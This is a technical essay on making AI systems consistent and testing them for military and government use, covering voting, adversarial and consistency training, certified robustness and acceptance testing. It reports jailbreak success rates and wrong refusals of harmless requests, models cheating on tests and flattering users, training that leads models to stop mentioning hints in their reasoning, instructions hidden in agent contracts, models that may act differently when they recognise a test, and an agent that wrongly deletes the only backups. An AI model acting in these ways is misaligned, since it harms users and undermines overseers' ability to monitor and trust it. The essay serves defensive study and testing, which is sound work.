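After an accident with ordinary software, an engineer tries to reproduce the fault. If an AI agent takes a harmful action in 1% of runs, an investigator who replays the situation 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A changed web page or an unannounced update can also stop a replay from reproducing the action.

This uncertainty makes attacks harder to notice. Suppose an attacker has tampered with one in 1,000 of an agent's inputs, and the agent fails on half of those and, at random, on 1% of normal inputs. Only about 5% of its failures are then due to the attacker, so an investigator who attributes a failure to chance will usually be right. If the random failure rate were 0.01%, the attacker would cause about 83% of failures, and each failure would deserve a full investigation. Reducing random failures therefore makes attacks easier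 to notice, even if it does nothing to stop them.

A government whose AI system has fired on the wrong vessel may also blame a hostile power for a random error, or attribute an officer's deliberate act to one. If nobody can reproduce the event, the other side has little reason to believe either explanation.

Good records solve part of the problem. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, proposes that agents' actions should leave tamper-evident records of the context, the decision and the outcome, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. But engineers also need to know whether a repair has worked. If the fault appeared in 1% of runs, they need about 300 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the new rate is lower. If the server can reproduce its results, they can replay the exact run that failed and see what the repair changes, although they still need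 varied tests to check that the fault does not appear elsewhere.

### When deliberate randomness protects

Determinism helps some attackers, as Joshi and colleagues argue, but randomness helps others. Compare a deterministic system that always fails on 5% of requests with a random one that fails on every request 5% of the time:

| What the attacker does | Chance of success, deterministic system | Chance of success, random system |
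|---|---|---|
| Sends one request once | 5% | 5% |
| Sends one request 20 times | 5% | 64% |
| Sends 20 unrelated requests once each | 64% | 64% |
| Reuses a request that worked before | 100% | 5% |

Someone who wants to extract dangerous information needs only one success and can keep the answer, so randomness gives them extra chances with no downside. By contrast, an intruder who wants to get past a camera may be able to rehearse against a copy of the system for months but has only one chance against the real one. The rehearsed trick will work if the real system is deterministic and identical to the copy, but if the system varies at random, the trick may fail, and the failure may lead to an arrest.

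The protection depends on how much the system's answers vary. Few real systems are as random as the one in the table, and randomness gives little protection against a trick that works on 95% of the random draws. Adding randomness to the answer also causes errors for honest users, whereas taking a majority vote over many random variants of an input aims to make the answer more stable.

Defenders can often gain more by randomising their checks. If human reviewers read a random 5% of conversations and an attacker makes 100 tries in separate conversations, there is a 99.4% chance that the reviewers will read at least one of them, and the attacker cannot know which. Repeated tries then work against the attacker, provided that the reviewers read one before the attacker has succeeded and recognise it as an attack.

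## Reducing inconsistency and proving limits on it

The easiest way to make a system more consistent is to give it fewer ways to vary. If that isn't enough, a developer can combine several answers, retrain the model, or try to prove that the answer cannot change within a stated range of inputs. These measures take more effort roughly in that order, and none of them deals with every cause of inconsistency.

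### Narrowing the task

The coastguard's ship-matching system has to cope with paraphrases because it accepts free text. The coastguard could replace the free text with a form that has menus for colour, length, number of masts and crane position. Officers who chose the same values would then send the model identical text, so their wording could no longer change the answer. The builder can remove other irrelevant differences, for example by writing all dates in one format and always listing the ships in the same order.

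A standard input form can hide a weakness without removing it. If the model favours the first ship on a list, a fixed order makes it favour the same ship every time. A form also moves some of the inconsistency to whoever fills it in. One officer may select "forward" for a crane that another would call "amidships", and a language model that converts old reports into form entries may react to their wording just as the original system did. The form also leaves out details it has no field for, such as fresh damage to the hull.

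Once the facts are in a form, part of the task may not need a model. Ordinary code can look up a grey, 60-metre ship with two masts and a forward crane and return the same ship every time. Rules that must always hold also belong in code. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, then turning the specification into permissions and checks that the agent cannot override. A model that fails to follow the instruction "never delete the register" in 0.1% of runs will probably delete it eventually. If the program that carries out the model's commands has no delete function, the model cannot delete the register through that program.

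*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a fixed list of actions for agents that manage cloud computers. The agent has no open command line. It fills in a contract that names the resource, the operation (such as "restart" or "scale") and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. A separate program then carries it out.

Many actions are harmless in one context and dangerous in another, so a list of permitted actions is not always enough. Under Errico's specification, software checks each of an agent's actions before it runs and always blocks some, such as deleting a production database. It judges others by what the agent has already done. Reading customer records and sending email may both be part of the agent's job, but an email to an outside address straight after the agent reads the records may be a leak. If the context is not enough to decide, the software suspends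 the action until it has more information.

Errico gives a specification but reports no measured gain. For inputs, Xie and colleagues did reduce variation by using more specific prompts.

A permitted action can still be wrong. He and Yu describe an agent that has to free up disk space and is allowed to delete old backups. It assumes that a folder called "active" holds unfinished backups and empties it, destroying the only working restore points. The command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it. Restricting actions limits the damage an erratic model can do, but the model can still choose erratically among the actions that remain, and permitting fewer actions makes it less useful.

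### Asking several times

If a system gives the right answer with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, the probability that a majority of $N$ answers is right (for odd $N$ and two possible answers) is

$$\sum_{k>N/2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With three votes and $p = 0.9$, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right about 97% of the time. Five votes raise this to about 99%.

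The system can also hand the case to a person whenever the three answers differ. This makes its own decisions even more accurate, but doesn't catch errors that all three answers share. The table compares three systems that each get 90% of single answers right. In the middle row, the system always gives the same wrong answer on 8% of inputs, and its remaining errors are independent.

| Errors | Majority of three is right | Cases that go to a person | Errors among cases the system decides alone |
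|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 97.2% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Eight in ten shared | 91.9% | 6% | 8.5% |
| All shared | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Shared errors remove most of the gain from voting and make the number of cases handed to a person misleading. The system makes far more mistakes on its own in the middle row than in the top row, but it hands over fewer cases, which looks like an improvement.

More votes do not solve this problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, show that the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often to that input. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, three votes are right only 35% of the time, and a very large number almost never. Voting has then turned an erratic error into a consistent one. For questions with two possible answers,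 Fortuna and Bertalanič also prove that any number of votes, however large, changes average accuracy by at most

$$2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the votes' errors. In the middle row, $r$ is about 0.78, so the limit is 3.9 percentage points, and the actual gain from unlimited votes would be 2.

Voting, which means having a model reason through a problem several times and taking the most common answer, worked well on early language models. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Wang and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. Different attempts went wrong at different steps, so the errors were nearly independent. The gain from voting shrinks as single answers become more accurate.

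Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no gain from voting in 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Most of the models gave their answer before explaining it. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 34.3% of the time, and a vote among five answers was right 34.1% of the time. At least one of 30 answers was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting does not identify which one. When five copies of a model were shown each other's answers and revised their own twice, accuracy rose to 61.9%. The gain was the same with one other copy as with 29, so most of it probably came from the chance to reason before answering again. These models are small, but the experiment suggests that extra computing time should go first to reasoning and then to votes.

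Using models from different companies helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

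*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote may have scored lower because the models shared errors or because weaker models outvoted a stronger one.

The builder also has to choose what varies between votes, because repeating an identical prompt can only average out random sampling and server effects. Reducing inconsistency across similar inputs requires votes from different wordings, option orders or camera frames. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests this on models that score how well a robot has carried out a written instruction. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases of the instruction made them more stable and accurate, but some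 contradictions remained, and each paraphrase needed its own query.

He and Yu combine voting with a fixed list of actions. A panel of language models reviews the cloud agent's contract before it takes effect. The panel must include different model families and different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and some roles have a veto. On test cases made up by He and Yu, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3% with the panel, and the review added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. If three reviewers each missed 18.5% of unsafe contracts independently, all three would miss the same one 0.6% of the time. The lower rate therefore implies that the panel's errors are unusually independent, or that its reviewers are individually better than the single reviewer. The test also left out ambiguous cases, which would probably cause the most trouble, and nobody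 else seems to have repeated it. He and Yu acknowledge that an attacker who hides instructions in the contract can reach every reviewer at once.

Handing a decision over to a person works only if that person has time to think. Errico points out that agents can carry out hundreds of actions a minute, and reviewers faced with that many start to approve everything. An attacker may also forge the approval request so that it describes a different action from the one that will run. Even so, a handover should not count against the system. Pan and colleagues consider a system to have worked reliably if it recognises a gap in its reasoning and asks for help. The acceptable number of handovers depends on the thresholds the buyer sets before testing.

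### Adversarial training

When the model itself reacts to the wrong things, the builder can train it on the inputs that fool it. *Adversarial training* adds an attack to every step of training. For each training picture, the software searches for the permitted change that increases the model's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. With weights $w$, picture $x$, label $y$ and permitted changes $\delta$, it looks for

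$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta}\; \text{error}(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big]$$

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested adversarial training on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, using attacks that changed each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 3.5% under attack. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87.3% and raised the second to 45.8%. Finding the attack took seven extra rounds of calculation per training step, so training needed about eight times as much computation.

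Later researchers improved on this with larger networks and far more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under attack in 2024, so their model still misclassified about a quarter of these simple photographs after changes that people can barely see.

The protection mainly covers the type of change used in training. A network trained against small changes in brightness may still fail when the picture is rotated or the object has a sticker on it. It may also have learned to ignore small changes that matter.

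### Consistency training

*Consistency training* applies a similar idea to language models, usually without an answer key. The model answers a plain question, and the builder then trains it to give the same answer when the question includes an irrelevant addition, such as "I like answer A". *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two versions. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) trains the model to reproduce its answer to the plain question word for word. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) instead trains the model's internal calculations for the altered question to resemble those for the plain one.

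The researchers applied both methods to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in a story or a role-play to get round a model's refusal. They collected requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when wrapped, about 800 to 1,300 depending on the model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Test | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
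| Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The two tests of this contain only 86 and 105 prompts, all chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals than the table suggests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such prompts to the training data would reduce wrong refusals, but they did not test this. The 2.9% of jailbreak attempts that still succeed are also useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

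The same approach can reduce sensitivity to paraphrase. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that look up documents before they answer. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's answers to paraphrases of a question agreed 77.8% of the time. The answers differed partly because different wordings retrieved different documents. When every paraphrase received the same documents, agreement rose to 88.5% without any training.

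The researchers then rewarded each answer for being correct and for sharing words with the model's answers to the other paraphrases. Agreement rose to 91.3% when each paraphrase again retrieved its own documents, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 56% to 77%. On two sets of open-ended questions, they rewarded only similarity. Agreement rose by 10 points on the first set and 6 on the second. Accuracy, as judged by another model, rose from 74% to 78% on the first set and fell from 61% to 59% on the second.

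This training takes a lot of computation because the software has to compare answers with each other. With six paraphrases of a question and four answers to each, comparing every answer with all the answers to the other paraphrases takes 480 comparisons. The researchers reduced this to 72 by comparing each answer with only three others. After training, producing consistent answers takes no extra computation, unlike voting. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* reports the same advantage for robot-scoring models trained to give paraphrases the same score.

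### Consistently wrong, or blind to real differences

Rewarding consistency can strengthen a fault that a model already shows consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave open models a known fault and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. When the fault was cheating on tests, for example by writing a program that contained the expected results, ACT reduced it by 55 percentage points and BCT by 49. ACT increased another fault, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, by 19 points. BCT increased it by 10, which could be due to chance.

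Africa and Mani suggest that the cheating took many forms, which conflicted when the model was trained to be consistent. Flattery always followed the same pattern, so training the model on its own answers made it flatter more consistently. The increase in flattery came almost entirely from models without the usual training to follow instructions. In models with that training, the average change was close to zero. Developers should therefore correct faults that already appear consistently before rewarding consistency, and test for them again afterwards. Irpan and colleagues guarded against the same danger by training only on requests that the model had originally refused.

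A second danger is that the model learns to ignore things it should notice. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four methods, including BCT and ACT. They tested hints such as "I believe the answer is B" on questions that the models got wrong without help. All four methods reduced the influence of wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much.

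People often give opinions because they know something, so a system that has learned to discount all opinions would lose useful information. A harbourmaster who tells a coastguard system "I believe it's the *Heron*" may have seen the ship leave that morning. Ignoring the remark may still look like success under the definition of equivalent inputs, because a bare hint is not evidence and should not change the answer. A test that contains only misleading hints would not reveal the lost information, which is another reason to include control pairs.

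The training's effect also depended on the hint's position. All training hints came before the question, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of its effect. An attacker could therefore try other positions. The researchers traced most of the remaining errors to the same parts of the network that had carried the hint's influence before training, so the training had weakened that influence without removing its source.

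Models may be able to learn to resist misleading hints without losing the benefit of good advice. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to resist such hints using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it answers to copy. A correct endorsement by an expert raised the model's accuracy by 7.3 points before training and by 12.7 points afterwards. The trained model also resisted wrong endorsements more often. This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that whether a model keeps benefiting from good advice depends on the training method and the examples.

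As a side effect, BCT penalises any mention of the hint, because it rewards the exact text of the plain answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that when a hint still changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned the hint much less often. Someone reading the model's reasoning to find out what influenced the answer would then miss the hint's effect.

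Their alternative, *rate matching*, rewards only how often the model chooses the hinted answer. Let $p_h$ be the share of replies that choose this answer when the hint is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. A reply to the hinted prompt receives the reward

$$-(p_h - p_0)(t - p_h)$$

where $t$ is 1 if the reply follows the hint and 0 if it does not. With $p_h = 0.40$ and $p_0 = 0.05$, following the hint earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14. The rest of the text does not affect the reward, so the model remains free to mention the hint. In most of their tests, the models mentioned it as often as before. Rate matching worked with 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000, but the model had to write 256 replies to each question. It does not solve the problem of correct hints, since it was one of the four methods that Gupta and colleagues tested.

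### Randomised smoothing

Tests can show that training has reduced the failure rate, but an untested input may still fail. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer does not change within a stated range of inputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived such a guarantee for a method that works with any image classifier.

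*Randomised smoothing* is a vote over noisy copies of one picture. The software adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and reports the most common label. Suppose a noisy copy gets the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The reported label cannot change as long as the picture changes by less than

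$$R = \frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.

The proof starts from the fact that changing the picture by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the votes can't change much. In the worst case, the most common label's probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/s)$ and the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/s)$. The label stays the same as long as its probability is higher, so setting the two equal and solving for $d$ gives $R$.

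With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two inverse terms are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R$ is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. In a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the guarantee covers the attack that turned "truck" into "bus" in the linear example. It also covers turning one black pixel white, a change of size 1, but not turning two black pixels white, a change of size 1.41.

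The software has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture for guarantees with 99.9% confidence. Classifying that many copies is far too slow for a camera that has to react at once. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the sample only shows that $p_A$ is at least about 0.99993, which limits $R$ to about 3.8 times $s$.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of size up to 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by having a second model remove the noise before classification.

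The main weakness is the measure of distance. Shifting a picture by two pixels can change thousands of brightness values, so the shifted butterflies would probably lie far outside the radius. The builder can check every small shift, since moving a picture by up to two pixels in each direction gives only 25 versions. Rotation allows infinitely many angles, but each rotation is described by a single number, its angle, which a proof can use. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, adapted smoothing to such changes and guaranteed a correct label for 30.4% of ImageNet pictures under any rotation of up to 30 degrees either way.

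### Formal verification

*Formal verification* proves that a network follows a rule for every input in a range, without relying on samples. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original decision table was larger than two gigabytes, so its developers approximated it with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or outputs "clear of conflict".

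In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote down rules that these networks should obey, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each network contains 300 simple units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units pass on their input, the network is a linear formula, and a standard method can determine whether any input breaks the rule. But there are 2³⁰⁰ such choices, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex rules out most of them without examining each one. It proved that the networks obey several of the rules, found inputs that broke others, and ran out of time on some.

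Network size is still the main limit on verification. Katz and colleagues showed that no known method for the problem is always fast, so a somewhat larger network can take far longer to verify. Newer tools calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's output and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the annual verification competition, can handle image networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers, but even small language models have billions.

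Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. In *Certified Training*, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a network that labelled only 52.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They could prove that its label would stay correct under the same changes of 8 brightness steps for 35.1% of all the photographs.

A proof holds only for the property it states and under the assumptions it makes. The ACAS Xu rules concern a single recommendation and assume that the sensors report the right distance and speed. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these rounding errors to construct inputs that fooled networks a verifier had declared safe.

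### Why nobody can prove that equivalent texts get the same answer

Proving that a model treats all equivalent inputs alike requires first defining which inputs are equivalent. For small changes to a picture, a limit on how much the pixel values can differ is enough, but language has no agreed definition of "same meaning" that a program could use. For example, whether "a crane near the bridge" is a fair paraphrase of "a crane forward of the bridge" depends on the task.

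Defining two texts as equivalent when most readers say they mean the same does not work either. Readers may accept "about 60 metres" as a paraphrase of "60 metres", "roughly 60 to 65 metres" as a paraphrase of "about 60 metres", and "over 60 metres" as a paraphrase of "roughly 60 to 65 metres", but reject "over 60 metres" as a paraphrase of "60 metres". A proof that required the same answer at every step would also require it for "60 metres" and "over 60 metres", which readers consider different.

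Researchers can prove limits on inconsistency when the permitted changes come from a fixed list. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gave each word in a film review a set of permitted replacements. With five replacements for each of 20 words, a review has 6²⁰ versions, or nearly four million billion. The researchers trained small models with a method that calculates limits on a model's output across all versions at once. These models classified 75% of reviews correctly under the worst substitutions the researchers could find, compared with 8% for ordinary models. The guarantee does not cover reordered sentences or words missing from the list, and a badly chosen replacement could change a review's meaning.

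Restricting the inputs removes the need to define when two inputs mean the same thing. If the coastguard's form allows eight colours, 40 lengths, four numbers of masts and four crane positions, there are 5,120 possible reports. A tester can run all of them on a server with batch-invariant kernels and a fixed model to establish how the system responds to every permitted input. Experts still have to decide which answers are right.

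A builder can also prove limits on what the whole system does without proving anything about the language model. A program that blocks every action outside a short list may be small enough to verify with conventional methods. The proof would not show which permitted action the model will choose, but it would hold for every wording of the input, including those an attacker invents.

### Matching the measure to the cause

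| Cause of the inconsistency | Measures to try | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A logged seed, or a vote over several answers | The vote makes a common wrong answer permanent |
| Server arithmetic | Batch-invariant kernels | Different wordings still get different answers |
| Wording or format | Standard forms, then consistency training on paraphrases | People fill in the form differently, or the model ignores a real difference |
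| Different wordings retrieve different documents | The same documents for every wording | The chosen documents are wrong or incomplete |
| Order of the options | A fixed order, or a vote over several orders | A fixed order makes a bias look like a firm answer |
| Vague requests | More specific instructions, handover to a person | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Hints or pressure from the user | Consistency training, with tests that include correct hints | The model discounts good advice or hides the influence |
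| Small crafted changes to a picture | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing | Shifts, stickers and other changes outside the permitted range |
| Shortcuts in the training data | New data that breaks the link between the object and its background | Votes by models with the same shortcut agree on the wrong answer |
| Training that could have produced many different models | A vote over separately trained copies | The copies also share some errors |
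| Many steps with tools | A short list of actions, checks in ordinary code | A permitted action is wrong in its context |

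## Testing a system before military or government use

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when a sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When it received data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time but still reported 90% confidence in its answers.

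This is a past case, and the 25% figure doesn't show how accurate current systems are. But the same problem can affect any buyer who tests a system in one set of conditions and uses it in another. Simpson blamed the training data. More varied data would help, but armed forces often cannot get it, because Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

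Simpson described a loss of accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. This does not measure inconsistency, because the number of missiles changed along with the angle. To document input inconsistency, a tester would have to record the same missiles with both sensors and compare the program's answers.

Other well-known failures are also ordinary errors, as far as anyone has shown. Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in images, identified about 60% of them correctly, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts identified 84% correctly. Military Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes an official who found subtle mistakes in AI-written battle plans, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained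 nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. The published facts in these cases do not show whether a second run, or an equivalent input, would have produced the same mistake, so a buyer who wants to know has to test for it.

### Acceptance in seven steps

Acceptance testing is the testing that a buyer does before putting a system into service. For an AI system, it can follow this order:

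1. Define the operating conditions. For a sensor system these include distance, angle, light and weather. For a language model they include its users, the documents it reads and its tools. An operator must be able to tell when the system has left these conditions, so "visibility above two kilometres" is better than "good visibility".
2. List the possible failures and set a limit for each according to the harm it could do. A single accuracy figure would give an attack on a fishing boat the same weight as an unnecessary second look. If the system writes free-text advice, as in the crisis simulations, experts first have to list the decisions that the advice can affect.
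3. Test equivalent inputs inside the operating conditions and at their edge. Inside, the answer should stay the same. At the edge, the tester learns whether performance declines gradually or collapses. The National Academies warn that AI models cannot reliably recognise data unlike their training data, so the buyer should not count on the system to notice that it has crossed the edge.
4. Test the operators and the system together. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed, so separate tests of the parts could miss the problem.
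5. Fix the version. This means recording the model, its instructions, its tools, the documents it can search, the sensor software and the server's settings. The Pentagon already requires part of this for another purpose. Under a rule that took effect in September 2026, teams that use AI to write software must record the models and versions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.
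6. Retest after every update to anything on that record.
7. Monitor the system in service, because real conditions change and some models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### A plan for a decision aid

Suppose a navy wants a language model to help officers on watch. The model reads crew reports and summaries of sensor data, then labels an approaching boat "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell", and the officer decides what to do. The operating conditions are one stretch of coast, visibility above two kilometres and reports in English from trained crews. All numbers in this example are invented.

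The worst failure is to classify a civilian boat as military, and the navy requires this error rate to be below one in 1,000 civilian boats. It accepts the opposite mistake at a rate below one in 100 military boats, because lookouts and other sensors would still be watching the boat. It also wants the system to give different answers for fewer than 2% of pairs of equivalent inputs.

| Test | Runs | Result needed to pass |
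|---|---|---|
| Civilian boats inside the operating conditions | 3,000 | Never "military" |
| Military boats inside the operating conditions | 300 | Never "civilian" |
| 1,000 of these inputs again, unchanged | 1,000 | None: this gives the baseline for chance |
| The same 1,000 inputs in equivalent form, such as a paraphrase | 1,000 | At most ten changed answers, none between "civilian" and "military" |
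| Control pairs, in which a deciding fact changes | 300 | The answer always follows the changed fact |
| Boats in visibility just below two kilometres | 300 | Always "cannot tell" |

The first two rows follow from the 3/n bound. In the fourth row, ten changes in 1,000 pairs give a flip rate of 1%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably below 2%.

At two seconds each, the 5,900 runs take a little over three hours. Collecting the cases takes far longer, because the navy needs thousands of real boats whose identity it knows. It can't replace them with many reports on a few boats. If the 3,000 civilian cases were ten reports on each of 300 boats, with a correlation of 0.3 between the outcomes for one boat, they would provide only as much information as about 810 independent cases. A test with no failures would then support an upper limit of one in 270 on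 the failure rate.

A strict test also rejects some good systems. A model that mislabels one civilian boat in 10,000, a tenth of the error rate the navy allows, has a 26% chance of making at least one such mistake in 3,000 cases and so failing. The navy could instead use 4,750 cases and allow one mistake, which supports the same claim and lowers the chance of rejecting this model to 8%. The navy has to choose between the two designs before testing starts.

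In the next test, one group of 40 officers judges 100 cases with the aid, and another group of 40 judges the same cases without it. At a rate of one mistake in 1,000 cases, the aid would probably make none in 100, so the tester plants five wrong answers for each officer in the first group. This gives the group 200 chances to catch a mistake. The planted mistakes should differ between officers, because a result based on only five would depend too much on how obvious those five were.

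If the officers catch 80% of the planted mistakes, and would catch real ones as often, a civilian boat ends up labelled "military" about once in 5,000 cases. If they catch only 10%, it happens about once in 1,100, and the officer adds almost no protection. Comparing these results with those of the group without the aid matters just as much. The National Academies expect users to judge an AI system against performance before it was introduced. If officers make fewer serious mistakes without the aid, the navy should reject it, however well the model did alone.

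After an update, the navy can rerun all 5,900 inputs overnight. If 40 answers have changed, experts need to read only those 40 to see how the update affected performance on the old cases. The update may still have created weaknesses that the old cases do not reveal, and a developer who has seen those cases may have tuned the model to them. Each test should therefore include new cases that the developer has not seen. The officers need another trial if the update changes how the answers look or which mistakes the model makes.

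Once the system is in service, the navy should record every use, not just every mistake. Ten mistakes are alarming in 1,000 uses but not in 100,000, and Pan and colleagues criticise incident reports that leave out the number of uses. The navy can also watch for changes that it can detect without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the model returned "cannot tell" in 8% of test cases but in 15% of its first 500 cases at sea. Chance would explain a difference of two or three percentage points, but not seven, so something has changed, perhaps the weather, the crews' wording or the model itself.

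The monitor that detects such changes also needs testing. The National Academies recommend simulating an attack that makes the model fail, to check that the monitor detects the failure.

### How the tests grow for an autonomous weapon

Now suppose the same model controls a weapon that attacks any boat it labels "military", without asking anyone. No officer catches its mistakes, so the model alone would have to match the error rate of one in 5,000 that it and attentive officers reached together. To show that it does, testers would need 15,000 civilian cases without a mistake, five times as many as before.

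Even a rate of one mistake in 5,000 decisions may be far too high, because a weapon can make many decisions. If ten weapons each assess 100 civilian boats a day for 30 days, they make 30,000 decisions and, at that rate, attack about six civilian boats. To keep the chance of any such attack below 1%, the failure rate must be below about one in three million. Testing alone could support a claim that the rate is this low only if the system handled about nine million civilian cases without a mistake.

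No navy could collect that many. It could narrow the operating conditions, for example to an area that civilian boats have left. If only one boat in 1,000 there is civilian, the weapons meet about 30 civilian boats in the month instead of 30,000. A failure rate of one in 3,000 is then low enough, and demonstrating it takes about 9,000 clean cases. The navy would also need good evidence that the civilian boats had left, and a way to switch the weapons off if they came back.

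A weapon that relies on its own sensors also has to be tested in each combination of viewing conditions. Four viewing angles, three distances, three light levels and four kinds of weather make 144 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each one takes 300 tests without a failure, or 43,200 in all. An average over all combinations is not enough. If they are equally common and the weapon always fails in one of them, its overall failure rate is only 0.7%, but an enemy who discovers that combination can use it every time. Random tests are also a poor way to find such a weakness, so a separate team has to search for it as an enemy would.

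### The American rules

The main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The National Academies quote its January 2023 version, which makes the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for evaluating those weapons under that office's oversight. The evaluation must cover realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do, and provide "sufficient confidence" that the programme has minimised the probability and consequences of failure. This is close to the procedure above, but the requirement gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so each programme has to work out its own limits and numbers of tests.

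It is also unclear which systems count as autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) identifies disagreement about the term's meaning as a critical gap and argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. A language model that recommends targets to an officer is hard to classify. It is a decision aid if the officer checks each recommendation carefully, but if the officer approves nearly everything, it needs almost the same tests as a weapon that acts alone.

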